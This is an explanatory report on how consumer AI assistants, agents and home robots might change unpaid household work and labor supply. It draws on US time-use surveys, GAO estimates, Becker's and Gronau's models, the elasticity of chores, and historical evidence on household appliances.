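# AI in the home: how it could change the use of time and the supply of labor

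## Unpaid work, paid work and the arrival of AI at home

Home production is unpaid work that people do for their own household, such as cooking, cleaning, filling in insurance forms and bathing children. People in the United States spend about as many hours on it as on their jobs. Chatbots, which reached the general public in late 2022, can help with the parts that consist of words and decisions. Companies have since begun to sell software that acts on its user's behalf and robots that move around the house. These products might free time at home, and some people might use that time to earn money, which would matter to employers and governments as well as to families. Economists have studied much the same question for decades for older inventions such as electricity, running water and the washing machine.

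### What counts as work at home

Economists use the third-party criterion to separate home production from other activities at home. An activity counts as home production if you could pay someone else to do it for you. Cooking dinner counts because you could hire a cook, but eating, sleeping and watching a film don't, because nobody can do them for you. The American economist Margaret Reid proposed the test in the 1930s. It usefully ignores how people feel about an activity, so weeding counts as work whether or not the person enjoys it. The test is harder to apply to childcare. Playing with a toddler counts because a nanny could do it, though few parents would consider the nanny's hour equivalent to their own.

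Market work is paid work, including self-employment. Care work is looking after children or people who are ill, disabled or elderly. It counts as market work when it is a paid job, such as a nursery teacher's, and as home production when a relative does it unpaid. Leisure is what people do with their waking hours when they are not doing paid or unpaid work, eating, washing themselves or studying, such as watching television, seeing friends, or enjoying sport and games.

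Labor supply depends on how many people want paid work (participation) and how many hours they want to work. A mother who takes a job after ten years at home raises participation. A nurse on three shifts a week who asks for a fourth raises hours but not participation. A household technology could easily change one without changing the other. It might save someone half an hour every evening, for example, but few employers will pay for work in half-hour blocks.

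The Bureau of Economic Analysis measures cooking, cleaning, child care, shopping, gardening and odd jobs around the house in its *Household Production Economic Statistics*, but leaves them out of US gross domestic product (GDP) because no market transaction records them. When a family stops cooking and orders in, GDP therefore rises, even though the family eats the same number of dinners. *$6 trillion a year in unpaid labor isn’t counted in GDP* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that conventional GDP grew by an average of 6.3 percent a year between 1965 and 2020, compared with 6.1 percent for a version that included household work. The economist Nancy Folbre told Osmonbekov that women's move into paid jobs had "artificially boosted" the growth rate, because GDP included their new wages but did not subtract the housework that went undone.

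GDP also misses unpaid work that AI saves people at home. If an AI agent saves a family two hours of paperwork, GDP rises only by the price of the subscription, unless someone in the family uses those two hours for paid work. Measuring the effect of AI on home life therefore requires looking at how people spend their time.

### How much unpaid work there is

According to *Unpaid Household Work*, a September 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), 87.3 percent of people do some home production on a typical day, for an average of about 3.72 hours. GAO values that day's work at around $70, or roughly $19 an hour. It estimates that home production nationwide was worth at least $5.6 to 6.0 trillion in 2024, about a fifth of GDP. Domestic tasks such as cooking and cleaning account for roughly three-quarters of the total ($4.3 to 4.4 trillion) and caregiving for the rest ($1.1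 to 1.4 trillion).

The care figure is low because GAO left out secondary child care, which means keeping an eye on children while doing something else. Adults who live with a child under 13 do an average of 5.1 hours of it a day.

That last number comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (ATUS, 2026), a yearly survey in which interviewers ask people by telephone to account for everything they did the day before. GAO used the survey's diaries for 2021 to 2024. The newest release covers 2025 and about 6,100 people aged 15 and over. Four of its categories together roughly correspond to home production and add up to 3.32 hours a day, the same as paid work including commuting and job search.

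| Average hours per day, 2025 | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household activities (cleaning, cooking, garden, paperwork) | 1.99 | 1.58 | 2.38 |
| Buying goods and services | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Caring for people in the household | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Caring for people outside it | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| **Unpaid work, sum of the above** | **3.32** | **2.69** | **3.92** |
| **Paid work** | **3.32** | **3.82** | **2.84** |
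| Leisure and sports | 5.16 | 5.58 | 4.76 |

Paid work looks short because these averages cover every day of the week and include students and pensioners. Averaging over everyone also explains the apparent disagreement with GAO. If 87.3 percent of people do 3.72 hours and the rest do none, the average is about 3.25 hours, close to the 2025 figure.

The sum is slightly too high because it includes time spent receiving services that can't be delegated, such as haircuts, but personal and professional services of all kinds take only six minutes a day. A bigger concern is that the survey has no diaries for September 30 to November 11, 2025, because a federal shutdown stopped the interviews. The bureau reweighted the later diaries to make up for the gap and says it can't quantify the effect.

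Women do nearly 50 percent more unpaid work than men, and men do about a third more paid work than women. Paid and unpaid work together take up 6.76 hours a day for women and 6.51 for men, a difference of 15 minutes. Men have 49 minutes more leisure a day, partly because women spend more time on sleep and grooming. GAO compares women's share of the people doing household work, 53.9 percent, with their share of the population, 51.2 percent. This makes the division look much more equal than it is, because it counts people rather than hours and most men do some household work on most days.

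The amount of unpaid work counted as care depends heavily on how activities are coded. ATUS codes making breakfast for a child as a household activity and watching television with a child as leisure. Ahmed and Hegewisch (2026), in *Unseen Efforts*, estimate that in 2024 women spent 2.5 hours a day on unpaid care and men 1.6. These figures are several times those for the ATUS care categories, presumably because they count much ordinary housework as care. They found that the gap between women and men was smaller than in 2018 but still substantial.

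The effect of AI on housework depends more on which tasks fill the hours than on the total. Cleaning and laundry, cooking and washing up, and gardening together take 88 minutes of the average day. Household management, which covers paperwork and planning, takes ten minutes. Fewer than one person in five does any on a given day, but those who do spend nearly an hour on it. Shopping for goods takes another eighteen minutes. Household management and shopping, the tasks that software could plausibly do through a screen, therefore take just under half an hour a day, and a program that halved that time would save the average person about fourteen minutes. These figures miss some thinking and planning, because people do it while driving or cooking and the time diary records only the main activity.

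### Consumer AI in late 2026

The products now on sale fall roughly into assistants and agents. Assistants answer questions and draft text. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude began as chatbots of this kind. Agents, such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, can also browse the web, buy things and send messages for the person who set them up. Robots are much rarer in the home. Thirteen percent of US adults have a robot vacuum with AI features, and machines meant to handle laundry or dishes are only starting to reach buyers.

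Estimates of how many people use AI vary by survey and date. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) reports that 49 percent of 5,119 adults surveyed in February 2026 said they use chatbots, and 24 percent said they do so daily. In 2024, 33 percent said they used chatbots, in response to a slightly different question. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* reports that half of the more than 2,000 adults polled had used an AI tool in the past week.

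By May the numbers were higher. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), a survey of 1,505 adults, found that 65 percent had used a chatbot in the past week, as had 49 percent of adults without a job. *Weekly AI Usage Up 36 Million Americans in Three Months* (Edison Research, 2026) reports the same share, or about 175.5 million people. The two sources differ sharply on how fast use grew. Both start from 52 percent, but Rainie and Anderson date that figure to early 2025 and Edison Research to February 2026, so the same increase took more than a year in the first and about three months in the second.

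Frequent use has certainly grown. The share of adults using AI on at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March 2026 to 19 percent in August, according to Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months*. Yet a quarter of Pew's respondents had already called themselves daily users in February. The most likely explanation is that people report more use when asked about their habits than when asked to count the days in a particular week. The exact level on any date is therefore uncertain.

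*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of adults told Pew they never use a chatbot, and that roughly seven in ten of those thought it unlikely they would start within a year. Most non-users who gave a major reason said they weren't interested. Use falls sharply with age, from 66 percent of adults under 30 to 23 percent of those 65 and over. This matters for housework because the age groups that use AI most do some of the least unpaid work. In the ATUS figures, people aged 25 to 34 do three hours of it a day, against four hours for people aged 65 to 74.

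People use consumer AI mostly for private purposes. Among ChatGPT users, 55 percent told Rainie and Anderson that they use it only for personal reasons, 6 percent only for business and the rest for both. But personal use is a broad category. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), the first in a monthly series, defines it as any activity outside a paid job. That includes both asking about a mortgage and asking for a joke, though only the first is home production. None of these polls measures time saved, and a person can consult a chatbot every day and still spend as long on housework as before.

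### The comparison with appliances

Few married women in the United States worked for pay in 1900, but most did by 2000. Over the same century, electricity, running water, refrigerators, washing machines and vacuum cleaners went from rare to common in American homes. One plausible explanation for the rise in paid work is that these technologies took over housework and wives used the freed hours to take jobs. If so, a technology that takes over more home production could raise labor supply again.

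The dates support the link between appliances and women's paid work less neatly than the century-long trend does. Women entered the labor force in large numbers in the 1970s and 1980s, but their participation leveled off around 1990 and has barely moved since, according to O'Hanlon (2026), in *Women, Work and Caregiving Through the Arc of Family Life*. Most American homes had electricity and running water well before the 1970s, and household equipment kept improving after 1990. Women's access to higher education and better-paid jobs, among other things, also changed in the 1970s and 1980s. The spread of appliances and the rise in women's employment may be largely unrelated, or appliances may have been necessary for a change that something else started.

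Bridgman finds in *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics* that home production has declined as a share of total output but remains a significant share of what Americans consume. Households are still by far the main supplier of the types of services they produce.

### Where saved time can go

If a device or a program saves someone an hour, they can spend it on paid work, care, leisure, or more of the same task.

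AI in the home would change labor supply only if people used the time it saved for paid work. Jobs and housework compete for the same hours. Among adults living with children under 18, those without a job spent 3.1 hours a day on household activities in 2025, and those with a job spent 1.7. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from people doing less housework because they took a job, and how much comes from people turning down a job because of what they had to do at home. Only the second group would take up paid work if a machine did the housework. Retired people who got an hour back would rarely spend it on paid work.

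Time diaries measure care less well than any other use of the time that AI might free from housework. Adults living with a child under 6 spend 2.3 hours a day on child care as their main activity, and adults with children under 13 do more than an hour of secondary child care during household chores. A father who no longer has to cook while his daughter plays on the kitchen floor might sit down on the floor with her. His diary would then show child care in place of cooking, even though he was already looking after her while he cooked.

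People already spend more of the average day on leisure than on paid work, and they watch television for half of that leisure time, 2.6 hours. Extra rest benefits the person who gets it, even though it adds nothing to labor supply or GDP.

When a task becomes easier, people may do more of it. They may wash shirts after one wearing, or compare twenty insurance policies instead of two because a chatbot can do it in a minute. Economists call this rising standards, and it can use up all the time saved. Three-quarters of chatbot users told Rainie and Anderson that they research products with the software. Some of them will have bought the same product sooner, and others will have spent longer on research.

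## What economic theory predicts when a household task becomes faster

The standard economic account of time at home comes from Gary Becker's *A Theory of the Allocation of Time* (1965). Becker argued that almost everything people do takes both time and goods. Earlier economists had usually divided life into work, which earns money, and leisure, which costs the wages a person could have earned instead. In Becker's theory, a household is a "small factory" that combines the things it buys with its members' time to make what they want, such as a meal, a clean shirt or an evening at the theater.

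Each of these products takes time as well as money. If a dinner takes $10 of ingredients and an hour of cooking, and the cook could have earned $20 in that hour, the dinner's full price is $30. A gadget that halves the cooking time lowers the full price to $20. The household is better off, because it can have the same dinners and some time left over. But the full price of home-cooked dinners has also fallen relative to other things it might want, so it may cook more of them, and the time it saves depends on how many more it cooks.

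### The elasticity of a chore

Economists use a task's demand elasticity to measure how people respond when the task becomes faster. It is the percentage by which people do more of the task when its cost in time and money falls by one percent.

Suppose that a task costs only time, as tidying mostly does, and that a new tool makes people A times as productive at it. Each unit of the task now costs 1/A of what it did before. If the elasticity is e, people do A^e times as much of the task. Since each unit takes 1/A of the time, the total time changes by the factor A^e × 1/A, which gives:

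**new hours = old hours × A^(e−1)**

The formula holds income and wages fixed. For a task that fills ten hours a week and a tool that doubles productivity (A = 2), it gives these results:

| Demand elasticity | How much of the task people do | Hours a week | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same as before | 5.0 | −5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | 7.1 | −2.9 |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 10.0 | 0 |
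| 1.5 | 2.8 times as much | 14.1 | +4.1 |

At an elasticity of one, people do twice as much and save no time. Below one the tool frees time, and above one the chore takes longer than it did without the tool. The household in the last row could have done the old amount in five hours but preferred to do more, which leaves it less time for a paid job.

The economist and columnist Tim Harford recounts in *Liberated by technology (again)* (2026) that washing machines saved a great deal of time on each load, but people responded by washing their clothes much more often. Dishwashers save less time per load, but people saw no reason to wash their plates more often, so Harford thinks dishwashers probably saved the average household more effort than washing machines.

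Harford calls the demand for clean clothes elastic, which is a looser claim than an elasticity above one, the level above which faster washing increases total washing time. If a machine makes washing ten times as fast and the family washes five times as many clothes, the elasticity is about 0.7 and washing time still halves. Only records of how people spent their time can show whether the elasticity for laundry was above or below one.

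The tasks that AI can help with probably differ just as much. A family files one tax return a year however easy filing becomes, so a program that halves the work should save nearly half the time. Planning a holiday or worrying about a child's rash has no natural end, so AI may save less time there.

The formula overstates how much time people put back into tasks that also cost money. In the dinner example, doubling the cook's speed lowers the full price of dinner by only a third, because the ingredients cost the same as before. Cooking time then falls from ten hours to seven and a half even if the elasticity is one, and it rises only if the elasticity is above about 1.7.

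Assuming a constant elasticity is also unreliable for very large improvements. At an elasticity of 1.5, a tool that made a task ten times as fast would raise the time spent on it from ten hours a week to more than 30, which is implausible for almost any chore. Once people have enough clean shirts, for example, the elasticity is close to zero. A chatbot that makes a task somewhat easier might therefore save no time, while an agent or robot that did nearly all of the same task could save most of the time it takes.

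### What people do with the saved hours

Becker's theory treats scrubbing a floor and lying on a sofa alike, as time outside paid work. Reuben Gronau separated them in *Leisure, Home Production and Work* (1976; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1977), using a test close to the third-party criterion.

In Gronau's model, people want leisure as well as goods and services, which they can buy with their wages or make at home. They start with the home tasks that are most worth doing themselves, so each further hour of housework produces less than the one before. Someone with a job stops doing housework when another hour of it would produce only as much as an hour's wage could buy. If she earns $20 an hour, she cleans her own kitchen as long as a cleaner would charge more than $20 for what she gets done in an hour.

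Now suppose that a machine saves her 2.9 hours a week, as in the second row of the table, and leaves her other tasks as they were. At her wage those hours are worth $58. This makes her richer, and richer people generally want more of most things, including leisure and goods, which economists call an income effect. To buy more goods, she has to earn more. If she takes 70 percent of the gain as leisure and the rest as goods, she has about two more hours off and works for pay about 0.9 hours longer. The 70 percent is only for illustration, since people differ and theory doesn't fix the number.

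A gift of money would change her paid work in the opposite direction. In Gronau's model, someone with a job who receives extra income from another source does the same amount of housework, takes more leisure and works less for pay, because the extra income already covers the additional goods they want. AI agents can save money as well as time. Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell (2026) point out in *AI, household time, and productivity* that AI may cut a household's costs by making it easier to shop around, which will change how the household divides both its time and its money. An agent that saves a family two hours of errands should slightly raise the amount of paid work its members want. If the same agent finds them car insurance that is $500 cheaper, that should slightly lower it.

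Gronau concluded that higher productivity in housework leads to more leisure, but that its effect on housework and paid work can't be predicted without knowing more about what improved. The machine in the example sped up a task she already did herself, and she soon had as much of its output as she wanted. Her last hour of housework used to produce exactly as much as an hour's wage could buy. If a tool instead made every hour at home more productive, that last hour would produce more than her wage could buy, and she would have a reason to do some things herself that she used to pay for.

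### Jobs that come in blocks

Few employers would let the woman in the example work 0.9 hours more a week. Many jobs are indivisible, meaning that a person must work a set number of hours in some period or not work at all. *Aggregate Implications of Indivisible Labor* takes this definition from earlier research. Gronau's model also includes the time and money that going to work requires, such as for the commute. These are the same for one hour of work as for eight, so a very short job is rarely worth having.

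Suppose a father at home could take a job of 20 hours a week with four hours of commuting. If he would give up at most 15 hours of leisure for the pay, the other nine hours have to come out of housework. A tool that saves him three hours a week would give him three more hours of leisure, but he would stay at home. If several tools together save him nine hours, he takes the job, and his paid work jumps from zero to 20 hours. The best-known model of the appliance era, by Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, centers on appliances that freed enough hours for wives to take jobs.

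The effect on paid work also depends on when the time is saved. Becker counted weekday hours and night or weekend hours as separate inputs, because people can't freely exchange one for another. Ten minutes saved on a shopping list at nine in the evening and five saved on a school form on Sunday can't be combined into a work shift. Software might save the average American fourteen minutes a day on paperwork and shopping, or just over an hour and a half a week, but mostly a few minutes at a time. A robot that cleaned the house and made dinner every weekday between three and six would free a block of time that someone could use for paid work.

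Small time savings can still raise employment when many people get them, because some of those people are already close to taking a job. *Aggregate Implications of Indivisible Labor* shows that total hours and earnings in an economy where people must work either fixed hours or not at all can be indistinguishable from those in an economy where everyone chooses their hours freely.

Suppose 1,000 people like the father would each take a 20-hour-a-week job if they had enough extra free time. The amount they need is spread evenly from zero to 24 hours a week. A tool that saves each of them three hours a week brings 125 of them into work. They add 2,500 paid hours a week, the same total as if all 1,000 had worked two and a half hours more.

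The result assumes that people at home are spread evenly by how much more time they would need to take a job. If most are retired or ill, or need 15 more hours rather than two, a small saving changes little because few are near the threshold. The saved time must also fit a work schedule, and scattered minutes often don't.

### When free time becomes more attractive

Technology improves leisure as well as chores, and better leisure can reduce labor supply. Becker considered a case in which everything people do outside paid work takes less time by the same percentage. Activities that use a lot of time and few goods, such as reading, become more attractive relative to others, so people do more of them and work less for pay. The income effect pushes the other way, because people who are better off want more goods and have to earn the money for them. Theory alone can't determine which effect is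 stronger.

Cheaper entertainment can also lead people to work less. In *Cheap Thrills*, Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023) fitted a model to data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and found that falling recreation prices could explain a large part of the long decline in working hours.

The most detailed attempt to measure this mechanism concerns video games. In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2021) compared ATUS diaries from 2004–07 with diaries from 2014–17. In the later period, men aged 21 to 30 did 36.6 hours of paid work a week, 1.8 fewer than in the earlier period. They spent 2.7 more hours a week on games and other recreational computing, an increase of 60 percent. The decline in work could have caused the increase in gaming, because men who lose their jobs have more time to play. Better games could also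 have made some men less willing to work.

To separate the two, the economists estimated how young men spend extra free time when the games stay the same. They compared states and industries, some of which the 2008 recession hit much harder than others. When young men had one percent more leisure, they spent about 2.5 percent more time on recreational computing, so the economists call it a leisure luxury. For other groups the figure was about one percentage point lower.

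The economists then compared computing with eating, sleeping and personal care, where they assumed that technology hadn't improved. Given how much more time young men spent on those activities, their computer time should have grown by 22 percent. The economists attributed the remaining 38 percentage points of growth to better computers and games.

Turning this into hours of work takes two more steps. Computing made up 7.8 percent of young men's leisure, and the study puts the responsiveness of leisure to the value of time at 1.19. Multiplying 38.3 by 0.078 and dividing by 1.19 gives 2.5, so an hour of free time became about 2.5 percent more valuable. For someone deciding how much to work, that is equivalent to a 2.5 percent pay cut. Earlier research suggests that a one percent pay cut lowers hours by about 0.86 percent if wealth doesn't change, partly because some people work less and partly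 because others stop working.

This method gives a fall of 2.2 percent in young men's working hours, nearly half of the decline recorded in the diaries. It gives a fall of 0.8 percent for women in their twenties and no decline for men over 30.

The estimate depends heavily on numbers that nobody observes directly. With other plausible values for two of the elasticities, the fall ranges from 1.5 to 5.2 percent. The model also has the same threshold as the formula for chores, so when a leisure activity improves, people spend more time on it only if its elasticity is above one.

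Kimbrough (2019), in *Xboxes and Ex-workers?*, responded to an earlier draft of the study and interpreted the diaries differently. Young men spent more time gaming, but their time on television, films and streaming fell by more. The increase in gaming was concentrated among young men who lived with their parents. In 2004–06 they played about two hours a week, as did other young men. By 2015–17 they played more than six hours, while the others played less than three.

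Gray Kimbrough also checked how much men played video games soon after leaving a job. Young men who had left a job in the previous few months and weren't looking for another played 4.1 hours a week, against 3.0 for employed men, a difference that was not statistically significant. Men who had been out of the labor force for longer played 10.4 hours. If games had drawn men out of work, the recent leavers should have been playing a lot too, so the results suggest that many men took up gaming after they stopped working.

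Kimbrough thinks that gaming became more socially acceptable for jobless men in their twenties, and that their employment fell mainly because employers wanted fewer of them. Kimbrough says that Abraham and Kearney, in an earlier draft of their 2020 review of the decline in US employment since 1999, also found the strongest evidence for causes on the employers' side and warned that the video game result depends critically on the model's assumptions.

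The comparison of recent leavers is good evidence that games aren't why most young men leave their jobs, but it is weaker evidence against a two percent effect on working hours. The sample was small, and if only a few of the men left partly because of games, their extra hours of gaming would hardly move the average. A change in norms wouldn't refute the study either, because Aguiar and colleagues count any general shift in taste toward gaming as an improvement in technology. If young men enjoy gaming more because people no longer look down on it, their free time is still worth more to them. It is harder to judge whether games simply replaced television. In the published version of the study, young men who spent more time on computers didn't devote a smaller share of their remaining leisure to television, which makes that explanation less likely. Better leisure probably did reduce young men's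 working hours somewhat, but the figure of 2.2 percent could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

AI could speed up chores and improve entertainment at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to tell apart. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a study of American households' web browsing, found that people spent more time on leisure websites after they started using ChatGPT. It attributes this to time saved on practical tasks, under the stated assumption that people weren't mainly using ChatGPT to support their leisure browsing.

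### Doing at home what people used to pay for

Suppose a woman who earns $20 an hour after tax pays a preparer $200 to do her tax return. Doing it herself would take twelve hours, worth $240 to her, so paying makes sense. With an AI assistant it would take her four hours, worth $80. She stops paying the preparer and does four hours of unpaid work that she didn't do before, even though the task has become three times as fast. The elasticity formula misses this case because it multiplies her original hours, which were zero.

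Labor supply could fall in this case because she has four fewer hours for everything else and needs $200 less. The preparer has also lost a client, which reduces the demand for labor.

Becker describes how shaves went from an important part of American barbers' sales in the 1920s to almost none of them by the 1950s, because men had bought safety and electric razors. Shaving at home saved them the trip to the shop and the wait in line, so it probably gave them more free time. Whether a service that moves home adds to unpaid work therefore depends on how much of the customer's time the paid version took. A father who used to drive his daughter to a tutor and wait in the car might save an hour if she learned with a chatbot at home, but he might save nothing if he had to sit beside her and check the answers.

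Coyle and colleagues argue that people could move more services back into the home now than in the past. They count eight types of paid service that households could often provide for themselves, including childcare, home healthcare and food services. These services accounted for about 11 percent of US jobs outside farming in 1990 and 15.7 percent in 2025. They add that AI is widening the range of things a household can do without hiring anyone. When activity moves from firms to households, official statistics may show lower productivity because they properly measure only firms.

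The 15.7 percent is a poor guide to how much work could move home soon. Childcare, home healthcare and restaurant meals depend on people who are physically present, because a program on a phone can't bathe a patient or cook. The services that software could take over most easily, such as coaching, interior design and filling in government forms, employ few people, although Coyle and colleagues say the scope of these services is growing. A large shift would probably require capable home robots.

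Much of the help people get from AI also doesn't replace anything they used to buy. Most parents have never hired a tutor, and few people consult a lawyer before signing a lease. When they ask a chatbot for this help, no tutor or lawyer loses a client, but the household now spends time on something it used to skip.

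## Time diaries and the record of housework since 1900

Theory does not determine how much more of a chore people do once it becomes faster, so researchers use records of how people spend their days. Time diaries of American housework go back to the 1910s, when most homes had no electricity, and cover the decades in which washing machines, refrigerators and vacuum cleaners spread. Researchers have nevertheless given two very different accounts of twentieth-century housework. In one, the time households spent on cooking, cleaning and laundry fell by more than two-thirds. In the other, the average American did slightly more unpaid work at the end of the century than at the beginning.

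### How a diary survey works

The Bureau of Labor Statistics draws its sample for the American Time Use Survey (ATUS) from households that have just finished the last of eight interviews for the government's monthly labor force survey. It picks one person aged 15 or over at random from each household and assigns that person a day of the week. Someone assigned Monday gets a telephone call on Tuesday about the day before. If she doesn't answer, the interviewer tries again on the following Tuesdays, for up to eight weeks. If interviewers accepted whichever day was convenient, the survey would include too many days that people had spent at home.

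The interview covers 24 hours, from four in the morning on the assigned day. The respondent lists her activities in order and says how long each took, and for most of them she also says where she was and who was with her. If she did two things at once, the interviewer asks which was the main one and, if she can't choose, records the one she mentioned first. The only secondary activity the survey records is looking after a child under 13. Coders then give each main activity a six-digit code from a list with 17 major categories.

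The coding rules determine what counts as housework. If a man helps his wife cook dinner, coders record food preparation, because the whole household eats the dinner. If he fills in an insurance application for her, they record help for another adult. They record the drive to the supermarket as shopping, because they classify travel by its purpose.

Half of the diaries cover weekends, which make up only two-sevenths of the week. The bureau collects the extra weekend diaries to get reliable figures for Saturdays and Sundays, then gives weekday diaries more weight in the averages. In 2025 people did an average of 4.26 hours of paid work on weekdays and 1.11 on weekend days and holidays. Weighting the two equally would give 2.7 hours a day, but the correct figure is 3.3.

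### What a single day shows about a week

A diary of one day is a poor guide to how a person usually spends their time. A nurse whose assigned day falls on her day off, for example, will appear to do no paid work and a lot of laundry. Unusual days like this cancel out across thousands of people, so multiplying the daily average by seven gives a sound estimate of the average week. By this method, people spent an average of 13.9 hours a week on household activities, such as cooking, cleaning and paperwork, in 2025.

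The averages don't show how a task is spread among people. On a given day in 2025, 10 percent of people worked in the garden, and they spent an average of 1.9 hours on it. These could be the same people every day, or everyone might garden once every ten days. If they are the same people, a robot that took over the garden would free nearly two hours a day for each of them, and some could fit in a part-time job. If everyone gardens once every ten days, the robot would free nearly two hours per person every ten days, too little for a job.

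The survey also can't show how a couple divides its work, because it interviews only one partner. If an AI agent took over a woman's paperwork and her husband then left more of the cooking to her, no diary would connect the two changes. The bureau considered interviewing whole households when it designed the survey but gave up the idea because of the cost and concerns about data quality (Woods and Denton 2025, *Comments received in regulations.gov on the American Time Use Survey*).

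### Diaries and recall questions

Many surveys ask people how many hours of housework they do in a normal week. The question is cheap to include and refers directly to the usual week. But respondents have to decide for themselves what counts as housework, remember every occasion and add up the minutes. They may count the same hour twice if they folded laundry while dinner was in the oven. The activities in a time diary have to add up to 24 hours, so overstating the time spent on one means understating the time spent on another.

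Press and Townsley (1998), in *Wives' and Husbands' Housework Reporting*, compared survey answers with diaries from similar people and found that both husbands and wives reported considerably more housework than the diaries showed. This would have little effect on studies of trends if the exaggeration stayed constant. But men who come to feel they should do more at home may also exaggerate more, in which case their reported hours would rise even if their actual hours didn't.

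It is even harder for people to say how much time AI saved them at home, because they have to estimate both the time they spent and the time they would have spent without it. A diary records only the time they spent, so researchers have to estimate the time without AI by comparing people with and without the technology, or similar people before and after it arrived.

### Fewer interviews and no code for AI

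The American Time Use Survey (ATUS) has become less reliable since it began in 2003. It had about 20,700 respondents in its first year and about 6,100 in 2025, which nearly doubles the random error in its averages. The response rate fell from about 58 percent in 2003 to below 40 percent by 2021. Weighting by age, sex and other known characteristics corrects some of the resulting bias, but it can't correct for differences in how people live. Abraham, Helms and Presser (2009), in *How Social Processes Distort Measurement*, found that volunteers are more willing to take part in the survey, so it overstates how much Americans volunteer. People too busy at home for a telephone interview might similarly be underrepresented.

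The federal shutdown in the fall of 2025 caused more damage. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Federal Government Shutdown*, interviewers worked extra hours afterward to make up for lost interviews, but response rates for the affected households stayed low because the bureau didn't extend its eight-week calling period. Diaries from November 12 to December 30 now represent the whole fourth quarter. Those seven weeks include Thanksgiving and Christmas, when many people cook and shop more, although the bureau says its data have historically varied little by season.

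The survey's future also looked uncertain for a time. In Marketplace's *Latest time use survey shows Americans are spending more time at home* (2025), the leisure researcher Geoffrey Godbey warned that the survey could be a target for elimination under a proposed 8 percent cut to the bureau's budget. The administration's plan for fiscal 2026, quoted in the American Statistical Association's *FY26 Statistical Agency Budget Developments* (2025), would have focused the bureau on the main economic indicators and on data that the law requires or uses. The association's later report, *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025), found that shortages of money and staff had already led the bureau to cancel some products, samples and services.

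The government approved continued collection of time use survey data in September 2025. Woods and Denton report that 81 public comments overwhelmingly supported this, but they say the bureau can't afford a larger sample or more regular questions. The bureau is developing a version that people could fill in online, which might raise the response rate, but has not set a date for it.

A sample of 6,100 can detect a large change in time spent on paperwork, but not a small one. Household management, which includes paperwork, takes only ten minutes of the average day. If the standard deviation among people who do it is about equal to their average time, the random error in a comparison of two years is about one minute in either direction, and weighting makes it somewhat larger. The survey would therefore detect the change if AI halved the nation's paperwork. But if a third of adults used AI to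 save a fifth of their paperwork time, the average would fall by only 40 seconds a day, which is less than the random error. Combining several years of diaries would help but would delay the answer.

Time diaries often miss mental load, the thinking part of running a household, because people do it during other activities. Planning a child's birthday counts as household management only if the respondent names it as her main activity. If she sits on the sofa and thinks about it, coders may record leisure, because the survey's definition of leisure includes "relaxing or thinking." A tool that did the planning for her could then appear to reduce her leisure.

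Time diary coders classify the activity and not the tool, so no code identifies tasks done through an AI system. Buying shoes is shopping whether it happens in a store, on a website or through a chatbot. If a respondent says she filled in a form with ChatGPT, her time is coded as household management, but if she says only that she was on ChatGPT, it may be coded as computer use for leisure. If an agent renews her car insurance while she sleeps, the diary doesn't record the task. Researchers would see only that people spend less time on insurance, which could also mean that they had stopped comparing prices.

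The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) proposed in July to add questions about AI to the American Time Use Survey. No federal survey yet links people's use of AI to a detailed record of their activities, according to the bureau's notice, quoted in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *Comment on changes to American Time Use Survey* (2026). The new questions would ask whether people have used AI tools and for which tasks, so that researchers could relate the answers to time spent on paid work, education, home production and leisure. The bureau plans to ask them for two years from January 2027. It still needed clearance from the White House budget office when FedScoop published *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026).

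Even with these questions, the survey will cover only one day for each person, with no diary from before that person started using AI. People who use AI for household tasks are younger than average and differ in other ways, so comparing their housework with other people's won't show how much time the software saved. Records of browsing and chats can follow the same people for longer, but they cover only what happens on a screen.

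### Housewives' hours in the 1920s and the 1960s

In 1920 a *Ladies' Home Journal* article claimed that appliances could save a family of four 18.5 hours of housework a week (Adamopoulou, Greenwood and Guner, *The Household Equipment Revolution*, 2024). Tests of single tasks made such claims plausible. In 1945–46 a federal agency for rural electrification studied laundry work among 12 farm wives. It estimated that washing a 38-pound load by hand took about four hours and ironing it another four and a half. With electric appliances and a supply of hot water, washing took 41 minutes and ironing an hour and three-quarters, together less than a third of the time needed by hand.

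The sociologist Joann Vanek checked whether housewives' working weeks had also shortened. Her paper *Time Spent in Housework* (1974) compared time records that home economists had collected from the 1920s onward, many from farm wives, with a national diary study from 1965–66. Women without a paid job spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s.

The mix of tasks had changed. Housewives spent less time preparing food and washing up, but more on shopping, managing the household and their children. They also spent somewhat more time on laundry, although most now had washing machines. Vanek thought families owned more clothes and washed them more often.

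Taken at face value, the laundry result suggests an elasticity of at least one, the level at which a faster chore stops saving time, but the response to the machines alone was probably smaller. If a load takes less than a third as long and the weekly hours don't fall, people must be doing more than three times as much laundry. Between the 1920s and the 1960s, however, incomes also rose, clothes became cheaper, and many families stopped sending their washing out to a laundress or a commercial laundry. Each of these changes would have increased washing at home even if machines had never improved.

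Vanek's comparison covers only full-time housewives, whose share of all women was shrinking. Women with jobs did about 26 hours of housework a week in the 1960s, around half as much as housewives. Suppose housewives always do 55 hours and employed women 26. If 20 percent of women have jobs, the average woman does about 49 hours. If 60 percent have jobs, she does about 38. The average falls by more than 11 hours even though neither group's hours have changed.

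The women who remained housewives in the 1960s may also have differed from those of the 1920s. Women with small children and large houses had the most reason to stay at home, and women with little to do there could more easily take a job. If appliances helped the second group into employment, the housewives' average would leave out the women who benefited most. Vanek's result therefore shows that appliances didn't reduce the weekly hours of full-time housewives, but it doesn't rule out an effect on women's paid work.

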